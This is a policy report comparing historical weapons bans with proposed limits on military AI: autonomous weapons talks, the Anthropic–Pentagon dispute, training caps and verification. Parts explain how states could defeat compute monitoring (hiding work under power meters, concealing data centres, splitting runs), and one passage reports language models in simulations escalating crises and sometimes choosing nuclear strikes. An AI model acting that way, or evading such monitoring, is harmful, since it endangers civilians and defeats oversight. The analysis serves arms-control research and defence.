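Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and the twelve cases fill only eleven of them. With so few cases, a rule can fit by luck. The best rule requires one condition and at least one of two others, and there are 105 possible rules of that form. If each rule classified the twelve cases at random, with even odds on each case, the chance that at least one got eleven or more right would be about 28 per cent. This figure is rough because real rules overlap, and it understates the risk because the seven conditions themselves come from studying these same cases.

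Poor Toulabi ran into the same problem with a more formal method. His analysis linked the end of Iraq's first germ weapons programme in 1978 to a combination of domestic unrest and the absence of a nuclear-armed rival. He writes that this makes little sense by itself, since the programme ended because of bad management and slow progress.

Hindsight makes the scores less reliable, especially for expected gain, which is disputed in five of the six cases of restraint. Historians can describe what a state hoped for and got from a weapon it used, but when a state held back they have to guess, and they may be too quick to conclude that the weapon was not worth much. If the three "No?" scores for gain became "Yes", the best rule would also wrongly predict breaches over American germ weapons and blinding lasers, and would sort only nine of the twelve cases correctly. Poor Toulabi cites the political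 scientist Scott Sagan's warning that analysts often start from a decision about weapons and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it.

Some conditions are also hard to see at the time. An outsider can judge whether an opponent has gas masks and bombers, or whether a state has a UN veto, but advocates and private beliefs usually come to light later. In 1972 foreign governments could see that the Soviet Union had a large microbial industry and faced no inspections, though the same was true of the United States. The details of Smirnov's and Ovchinnikov's lobbying emerged decades afterwards.

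Cases outside the table give mixed results. The rule correctly flags Egypt's use of gas in Yemen and, if the accusation against Russia is true, the use of tear gas in Ukraine, which is easy to deny. But it also flags the Soviet Union's war with Finland and probably France's war in Algeria, and neither state used lethal gas. The rule seems better at showing where a ban is in danger than whether it will break.

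False alarms matter more when breaches are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that five of every 100 states under strain break a ban. If the rule flags all five and one in six of the others, as in the table, it flags about 21 states, of which only about one in four breaks the ban. The share of correct flags could be higher in practice, because the table's cases of restraint include some of the hardest tests on record, and milder cases should produce fewer false alarms.

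Undiscovered breaches would introduce a different bias. Programmes with the best cover are the most likely to stay hidden, so the table probably understates how much civilian cover helps a state to cheat. Even a declared programme can stay partly hidden. South Korea declared its former chemical weapons to the OPCW, but under a confidentiality agreement the organisation refers to the country only as "an unnamed state party".

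## Which limits on military AI exist or have been proposed?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The general laws of war cover it as they cover any weapon, and the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) confirmed this for autonomous weapons in September 2026. Governments banned blinding lasers under the CCW in 1995, but its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on a binding rule. The other limits now in place are voluntary declarations, national policies and the terms on which companies sell their models.

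### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has switched it on. Some guns that defend warships against missiles can already work this way. A landmine arguably fits too, since the victim's step sets it off and nobody chooses the victim.

The CCW's group of government experts spent three years defining lethal autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The verbs were disputed because a system has to do all three things to count, so each verb narrows the definition. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) recorded the return of "identify" to the text. The US Defense Department's definition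 mentions only selecting and engaging.

According to an automatic UN transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, explained on 4 September 2026 that the final wording defines a system by what it can do. The group considered definitions based on a system's purpose or main function but did not adopt them, so a manufacturer could not escape the definition by calling an armed drone a surveillance aircraft.

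In den Bosch also distinguished between targets that people choose and targets that they only describe. A drone sent against a specific tank column that officers have chosen seems to fall outside the definition, but one sent to patrol an area and attack any tank it finds meets it, because its software selects which tanks to attack.

States disagree about the definition of an autonomous weapon mainly because it decides which of their weapons a future rule would affect. A wide definition could cover air defences that many armies already own, and a narrow one could cover almost nothing. In 2022 China proposed treating an autonomous weapon as unacceptable only if it was lethal, operated without any human intervention, could not be stopped, struck indiscriminately and could teach itself new behaviour. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so armies would give up little if it were banned.

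States are just as divided over how much control a person must keep. The draft that Al-Monitor (2026) described in March asked for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Russia says each state should choose its own form of control. Turkey accepted the final report on the understanding that control does not mean constant direct control of a weapon at every stage of its use.

### The talks in Geneva

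The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report by consensus. Besides the definition, the report contains a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result", according to another automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Austrian delegate said that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France listed some of the gaps, including legal reviews of weapons that change after approval and limits on how far a system may alter its own mission.

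The report is not binding. Members had to decide at a review conference in November whether to turn it into a treaty.

| State or group | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and autonomous weapons could even reduce harm to civilians |
| United States | Voluntary norms, and several more years of expert work on how existing law applies |
| China | Further rules within the CCW, under a mandate that every member accepts |
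| India | More discussion, and no stigma attached to the technology |
| Turkey | No binding treaty |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Immediate talks on a binding protocol |

The seven states in the last row had wide support. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as supporting a binding text or being open to negotiating one, so fewer may be firmly committed.

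The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Russia held up the conference on its first day, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the rest of the week. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, members would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

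Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the final talks were private, so his details come from one side, though other reports agree on the outcome. In his headline, he blames both Russia and the United States, but all the objections he describes from the last hours came from Russia. The United States had already said it preferred voluntary norms, and it did not need to object openly while Russia was doing so.

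The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument. Its members will decide only afterwards whether the text will be binding. The previous mandate, reproduced in UN (2025), asked the group only for "a set of elements of an instrument". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement in 2026.

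The Red Cross's working paper of August, ICRC (2026), proposes what a treaty should contain, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a law blog post of 3 December, again argues for a specific ban on such weapons. This ban would leave armies free to use autonomous weapons against missiles, ships and empty vehicles, which makes it easier to accept than a complete ban. Supporters could also negotiate it outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, after the CCW had failed to ban them, but the largest military powers stayed out.

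### Voluntary commitments

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It asks governments to test military AI, review its legality, train the people who use it, and build in ways to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. It also asks that senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. It creates no legal duties and sets up no inspections.

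The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. China endorsed the statement from the first summit, at The Hague in 2023, but not the one from Seoul in 2024. The third took place in Spain in February 2026. SEPOS, the Swiss government's security policy office, described its aims as raising awareness and working on practical measures. About 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, down from around 60 signatories at each earlier summit, and neither the United States nor China signed. Support has fallen while armies have been using more AI.

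The narrowest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. After a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese governments each published an account in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only limit on military AI that the two countries' leaders have affirmed together. Neither account defines control, and neither country can check the other's command systems. The commitment also allows AI in early warning, where software could shape a president's understanding of events before anyone decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

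The US Defense Department has a more detailed rule, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises, and lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the reviews for urgent military need. Because it is department policy, the government can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country.

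### Limits that companies set

AI companies have set some limits themselves. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its terms in January 2024.

Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the US military but did not allow them to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded contracts that permitted any lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle, and he called partly autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine vital.

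The next day President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might let an enemy tamper with military systems. Anthropic sued. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related order.

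The department said it had no plans for the two uses that Anthropic excluded, and objected to a supplier deciding what the military could lawfully do. That objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Anthropic could answer that there is little law on autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" permits a great deal. A company can restrict only its own products, and OpenAI announced a contract with the department within days of the department's break with Anthropic.

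### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, by then a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Because many teams work at once, this rate does not show how long anyone spent checking a target.

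One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so no official investigation has publicly established what part, if any, the software played. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) includes Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

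Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on strikes and that he did not know whether Claude had any role at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). If he is right about the final decision, Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons did not forbid this use.

The war is good evidence that the American military already relies on AI to find and process targets at scale, but not that machines chose whom to kill. Swissinfo makes the same distinction about reported American use of AI in the Middle East, and notes that neither the UN nor the Red Cross could confirm that anyone had ever used an autonomous weapon. Activists say that drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts.

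A system that recommends targets for an officer to approve also falls outside the CCW's definition, because a person intervenes before the attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore take effect without restricting the way the United States selected targets in Iran, even if officers approved the software's suggestions almost automatically.

### Capping the training of powerful models

Another group of proposals would limit the models themselves. Companies train the most capable models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips in large data centres. A treaty could cap the calculations used to train a model, and inspectors could look for the chips. Since the same general model can write software, find security flaws and sort intelligence, a cap would hold back many military uses at once.

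The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty of this kind in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Outside estimates suggest that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations as the upper limit, so the draft would ban training models well below today's best. Members would also have to register groups of more than about 16 leading chips.

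Better training methods produce stronger models with the same number of calculations, so a fixed cap would allow stronger models every year. The draft therefore also restricts research into such methods, which would be much harder to monitor than a data centre. A cap would also do little about autonomous drones, because software that recognises a tank in a camera image needs far less training than a general model.

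No treaty contains such a cap. The closest binding law is the European Union's AI Act, which places extra safety duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act does not ban training such models, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

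## Which of the conditions would apply to limits on military AI?

No state has yet had to keep a binding limit on military AI in wartime, so any forecast depends on comparison with older bans. The proposals differ too much for one answer to cover them all, and four of them are worth comparing:

- Autonomous weapons: a ban on using weapons that select and attack people without human control. Drones that a person flies remotely would stay lawful.
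- Nuclear decisions: a rule that a human makes every decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still help with early warning and planning.
- Cyber operations: a ban on certain attacks by AI systems. This is the least developed idea of the four, so suppose it forbids AI systems to sabotage hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems on their own.
- Training: a cap on the number of calculations anyone may use to train a model.

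The first three are use bans. The cap is closer to a possession ban, because it would stop a state from acquiring the most powerful models.

### The seven conditions applied

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear decisions | Cyber operations | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gain | Yes. Autonomous drones keep working when the enemy jams their radio links | Rarely. Mainly for a state that fears a first strike would kill its leaders | Yes. AI systems could attack many networks at once | Yes. A stronger model helps with many military and commercial tasks |
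| No reply | Sometimes, though drones and software spread fast | No. The rivals that matter have nuclear weapons | Partly. A victim can reply once it knows who attacked | For some months, until a rival trains its own model |
| Advocate | Yes. Drone units and manufacturers | Weak. Leaders would lose their own power to decide | Yes. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units | Yes. AI companies and their government customers |
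| Cover | Yes. The same drone can fly with or without an operator | Yes. Outsiders cannot inspect command software | Yes. Attackers can hide, and defenders use similar tools | Partly. Commercial data centres offer cover, but large ones are easy to find |
| Rival cheating | Likely. Neither side could rule it out | Possible, but a rival's breach gives little reason to copy it | Very likely. States already break into each other's networks | Depends on the monitoring |
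| Low penalty | Yes for great powers | Yes. A breach might never come to light | Yes. Victims often cannot prove who attacked | Yes for the United States and China |
| Unclear rule | Yes. Governments disagree about what human control requires | Yes. Nobody has defined control | Yes. Spying and sabotage begin the same way | Partly. The number is clear, but a state could split one run into several |

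In the historical cases, the best predictor of a breach was a high expected gain combined with either good cover or an opponent unable to reply. That combination clearly applies to autonomous weapons and cyber operations, less clearly to the training cap, and hardly at all to nuclear decisions. These scores are judgements about unfinished agreements, so they show only which limits would come under the most strain.

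### Why human control is easy to remove

An operator usually steers an attack drone by radio, and the enemy can jam the signal. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets still works after the link fails, so heavier jamming makes autonomy more valuable. Russia and Ukraine also avoid jamming by steering drones through long optical fibres, although the fibre limits a drone's range.

Speed is another motive for removing human control. Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that a remote operator loses seconds to the radio link and perhaps minutes to thinking, while an autonomous weapon can react in a fraction of a second. The delay matters little against a weak enemy, but against an equal one it can mean losing the target or the drone. States mostly used gas on opponents who could not reply in kind, whereas the temptation to remove human control may be greatest in wars between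 equals.

A state could remove that control with a software update. It would have to write and test the targeting software first, but it could do much of that lawfully, because a program that highlights targets for an operator has to recognise the same targets. An army could then load the software onto thousands of drones within hours, so breakout time would be far too short for other governments to respond.

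Retaliation would also work less well than it did for gas, because soldiers usually know when they have been gassed but can't tell whether a person approved a drone attack. Their government might miss a real breach or retaliate for one that never happened, and Morrow's work on the laws of war suggests that this kind of uncertainty makes restraint hard to maintain.

Altmann accepts that inspectors could not confirm in advance that a drone is unable to attack on its own. Armed forces would refuse to open their software, and a state could change it after the inspectors left. He proposes checking attacks afterwards:

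1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. The drone keeps its own record of when it fired.
2. A computer turns each record into a short code. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A treaty organisation collects the codes during the war, while each state keeps its own records.
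4. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of some attacks, chosen at random or because they look suspicious. It recalculates the codes to make sure that nobody has altered the records.

The method would expose a state that invented an operator after the event, but not an attack that nobody logged. A video of an operator's hands also cannot show whether the operator thought about the target. Altmann suggests looking for other signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or swarms too large for the available operators, and says researchers still need to study how states might cheat. Even if the method works, the evidence would arrive after the state had gained the military benefit, and a state at war might refuse to hand over its records.

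### Nuclear decisions and cyber operations

The nuclear rule is just as hard to check but much less likely to fail, because most leaders have their own reasons to keep it. A president who let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons would lose the most important power of the office and risk a war by mistake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites experiments in which language models playing national decision-makers sometimes escalated simulated crises suddenly and, in rare cases, chose nuclear strikes.

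China and the United States jointly affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Russia told the 2026 review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. The three states with the largest nuclear arsenals have therefore endorsed the principle in some form.

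A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has the strongest reason to automate nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to launch the missiles. Gradual change seems a greater danger than an open breach of a limit. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI to sort information, so software could steer a decision that a human still formally makes.

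Almost every condition is unfavorable to the cyber ban. The victim may see only that its systems have failed, and then has to work out who attacked and whether an AI system was acting alone. Spies who enter a foreign power grid's network need much the same access as saboteurs. Companies also look for security flaws to repair them, so a state could develop the necessary skills openly. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons among the technologies least suited to arms control.

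Breaches of a rule about targets would be easier to judge than breaches of a rule about AI. If states promised not to disable hospitals by any digital means, nobody would have to establish what kind of software an attack used. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a similar approach for other systems, such as rules on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, whatever algorithms the ships use. The victim of a cyberattack would still have to identify the attacker.

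### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre explain the success or failure of arms control by how much governments want a limit (desirability) and whether it could work (feasibility). Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can follow it, whether states can check each other and how many countries must take part. Lamberth and Scharre developed this framework from earlier lists by Crootof and another legal scholar, Sean Watts, who both rate a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

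The nuclear rule does well on these conditions, except for verification. Its appeal is strong, it is easy to keep and it needs only the nine states with nuclear weapons. A training cap also needs few states and has a measurable limit, but governments would have to give up something they may consider decisive. The ban on autonomous weapons needs many more countries, since drones are cheap, and armies could break it by accident. A weapon meant for vehicles might attack people, much as German bombers hit London by mistake in 1940. The cyber ban does badly on almost all the conditions, although many governments would probably agree that attacks on hospitals are horrible.

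The framework includes the number of necessary parties and the ability to comply, which the seven conditions leave out, but it gives less attention to institutional advocates and protectors. In both, hindsight can distort judgments of what a weapon was worth.

### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

A training cap would be much easier to monitor than the other three limits because large training sites are hard to hide. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. A site that large needs a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated how visible smaller sites would be, measuring their size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

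The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes an H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 40 per cent of that in practice.

| Chips | Power | What outsiders could see | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month |
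| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 9 to 10 months |

Satellite images can therefore support a high cap much better than a low one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight verification proposals, four of which set an outright cap on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the lowest cap, a site with 1,000 chips, which satellites might well miss, could break the rule in little more than a month. At the highest, even 10,000 chips would need about eight years. But a high cap would allow far more powerful models.

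The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from one program for spotting data centres in satellite images, which found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Deliberate concealment would make sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Monitors would also be unable to account for some of the chips already in circulation. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Monitors could more easily track each new chip from the factory to its data centre, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they need.

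The cap would also weaken with time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years at the lowest rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that once needed nine times as much computing. Researchers are also learning to train one model across several smaller sites. Once a dangerous model exists, a few chips can run it and a single hard drive can hold a copy, so no state could prove that it had deleted every copy.

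### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what it is doing, since running a finished model would remain lawful. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting the speed of links between chips, because large training runs need much faster connections than running a finished model does.

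| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what each chip ran | A supplier that tampers with the chips; older chips without secure features |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Data flows that do not match the declared work | Disguised traffic; the strongest versions also need new hardware |
| Limits on links between chips | Large training runs, while permitting ordinary use | Training methods that need little communication |
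| Power meters and other sensors | Activity well above the declared amount | Hidden work that uses little energy |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret sites, false declarations and banned research | A small, loyal staff |
| National intelligence | The same, without the other state's consent | Good concealment; other states may not trust the findings |

Whistleblower programmes are almost ready to use, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that the hardware checks best suited to a treaty mostly need more research, and that those available now suit it poorly.

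Power meters show why the technical problems are hard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy a chip uses for one calculation varies with the data, the number format and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the overhead is fixed, the most work an operator can hide is

> hidden work = declared work × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

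Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator declares 50 units of work and that each unit takes between 1 and 2 units of energy. An honest operator could use 100 units of energy on the declared work. A cheating operator could do the declared work with 50 units of energy and use the other 50 to do 50 units of hidden work. The meter would read 100 in both cases.

Kimpson and colleagues also allow for uncertain overhead and for the machine's limited capacity. On Nvidia's A100 chip, they found that a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. This is a cautious upper limit, but a cheater could schedule work to hide at least 41 per cent. Strict extra conditions, including rerunning the declared work, lowered the upper limit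 to about 6 per cent. Meters are therefore useful only as part of a larger system.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. The record would be evidence of what work the chips had done, but it would not settle whether that work was allowed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code. He says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

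### Inspections that reassure and reveal

States can also be less willing to accept inspections that reveal more. Daley considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs and let monitors check them. This would warn each side of the other's progress without capping it. Even these checks might show monitors how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, which sites do secret work and how a leading company trains its models.

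He describes a cycle that could defeat the agreement. Each government restricts access because it fears spying, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and these increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools may speed up the cycle, since they can find violations but also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. For example, a series of reports on chip use might reveal the timing of a company's experiments, and a rival could analyse stored reports again years later with stronger tools.

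Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that monitoring systems would separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what monitors had collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He also thinks the agreement would need consequences set in advance, and that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

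He bases his argument on nuclear negotiations and on Coe and Vaynman's work, and no AI inspections have tested it. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors after it had ended its banned programmes is good evidence for the first part of the cycle. The claim that better tools would make agreement harder is more speculative, because such tools could also let monitors learn enough from fewer records.

### Is AI like gas, germs or electricity?

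Researchers disagree about how useful the older bans are as guides to limiting military AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models its proposed chip inspections on the OPCW's system of declarations, routine visits and surprise inspections. It argues that this system makes secret chemical programmes difficult to maintain, though Syria kept part of its programme for years. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) cite the germ weapons ban's failure to detect the Soviet programme as a warning. Wan and colleagues add that an AI model built for logistics can be used for targeting, much as biological equipment can be used for both medicine and weapons.

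Fujimoto and Benz prefer the nuclear comparison because rival powers negotiated checks on weapons that threatened their existence. They acknowledge that companies lead AI development, that AI is digital and that it changes much faster than nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors could also measure something physical, such as the neutrons that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one under the 1987 treaty, but no comparable measurement shows what harm an AI system might do.

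Lamberth and Scharre call AI "more akin to electricity" than to a particular weapon. They argue that agreeing to keep it out of war altogether would be like nineteenth-century states agreeing on "No industrialization". Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, adds that algorithms leave few physical traces and warns that bans usually collapse when a technology becomes central to military power.

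The electricity comparison is a strong objection to a ban on all military AI but a weaker objection to the four narrower limits. Chemistry was also a broad and useful science in 1925, and governments banned one military use of it without closing their chemical plants. Lamberth and Scharre themselves treat the industrial age as a guide. They argue that the limits on submarines and bombers failed because of how those weapons worked in war, and that states had no trouble defining a submarine.

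Trabucco's point about usefulness is harder to answer, since most lasting bans covered weapons of modest value. The naval treaties are a partial exception. For more than ten years they limited battleships, which admirals then thought decisive and which states could count. The treaties are probably the best comparison for a training cap, because large data centres, like battleships, are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. Gas is a closer comparison for autonomous weapons used against people, though a gas attack is much easier to recognise. Cyber operations have most in common with germ weapons, since states can prepare both under cover of lawful civilian work.

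### Design choices and their drawbacks

Simple rules have a better record. "No autonomous attacks on people" would be easier to judge than a requirement for "appropriate" human control. Lamberth and Scharre mention an even simpler option, a ban on all small armed drones whatever their software, because inspectors can see a drone's size and weapons. But it is probably too late for such a ban. Altmann counted about 40 countries with armed drones in 2024, and he thinks they will not give them up soon.

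A simple rule can also leave an obvious loophole, as the 1899 ban on gas shells did. A training cap could have a similar loophole. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities when they use more computing time on each problem, without further training.

Early agreement is easier because armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon. For that reason, Altmann thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is still possible, but will be for only a few more years. Barnett considers progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, so he wants governments to start tracking chips before they decide whether to restrict AI. But early rules often misjudge how a weapon will develop. The delegates of 1907 protected "undefended" towns without foreseeing that air defences would be poor at stopping bombers. Governments would also have to bear the costs of monitoring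 now, although some of them doubt the danger.

Agreements that need few members are easier to reach and monitor. A cap on AI training could begin with the United States, China and the few countries that supply the chip industry. But as training came to need fewer chips, more countries would have to join, and those left outside could undermine the deal. China, for example, was free to build medium-range missiles, which gave both Russia and the United States a reason to resent the 1987 treaty that barred them from doing the same.

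A ban on autonomous weapons can't rely on a small group of countries, since so many can make drones. Wan and colleagues recommend the method that produced the 2008 cluster munition convention, in which willing states set a deadline and allowed voting so that no single country could block the result. 111 states joined the convention, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions.

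According to Computer Weekly, the major military powers are likely to stay outside a treaty on autonomous weapons too. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz's warning that negotiations may lose touch with "on-the-ground realities". If Russia stayed out, any neighbours that joined would have to give up a weapon that Russia could still use. Five of its neighbours left the landmine treaty to escape that position.
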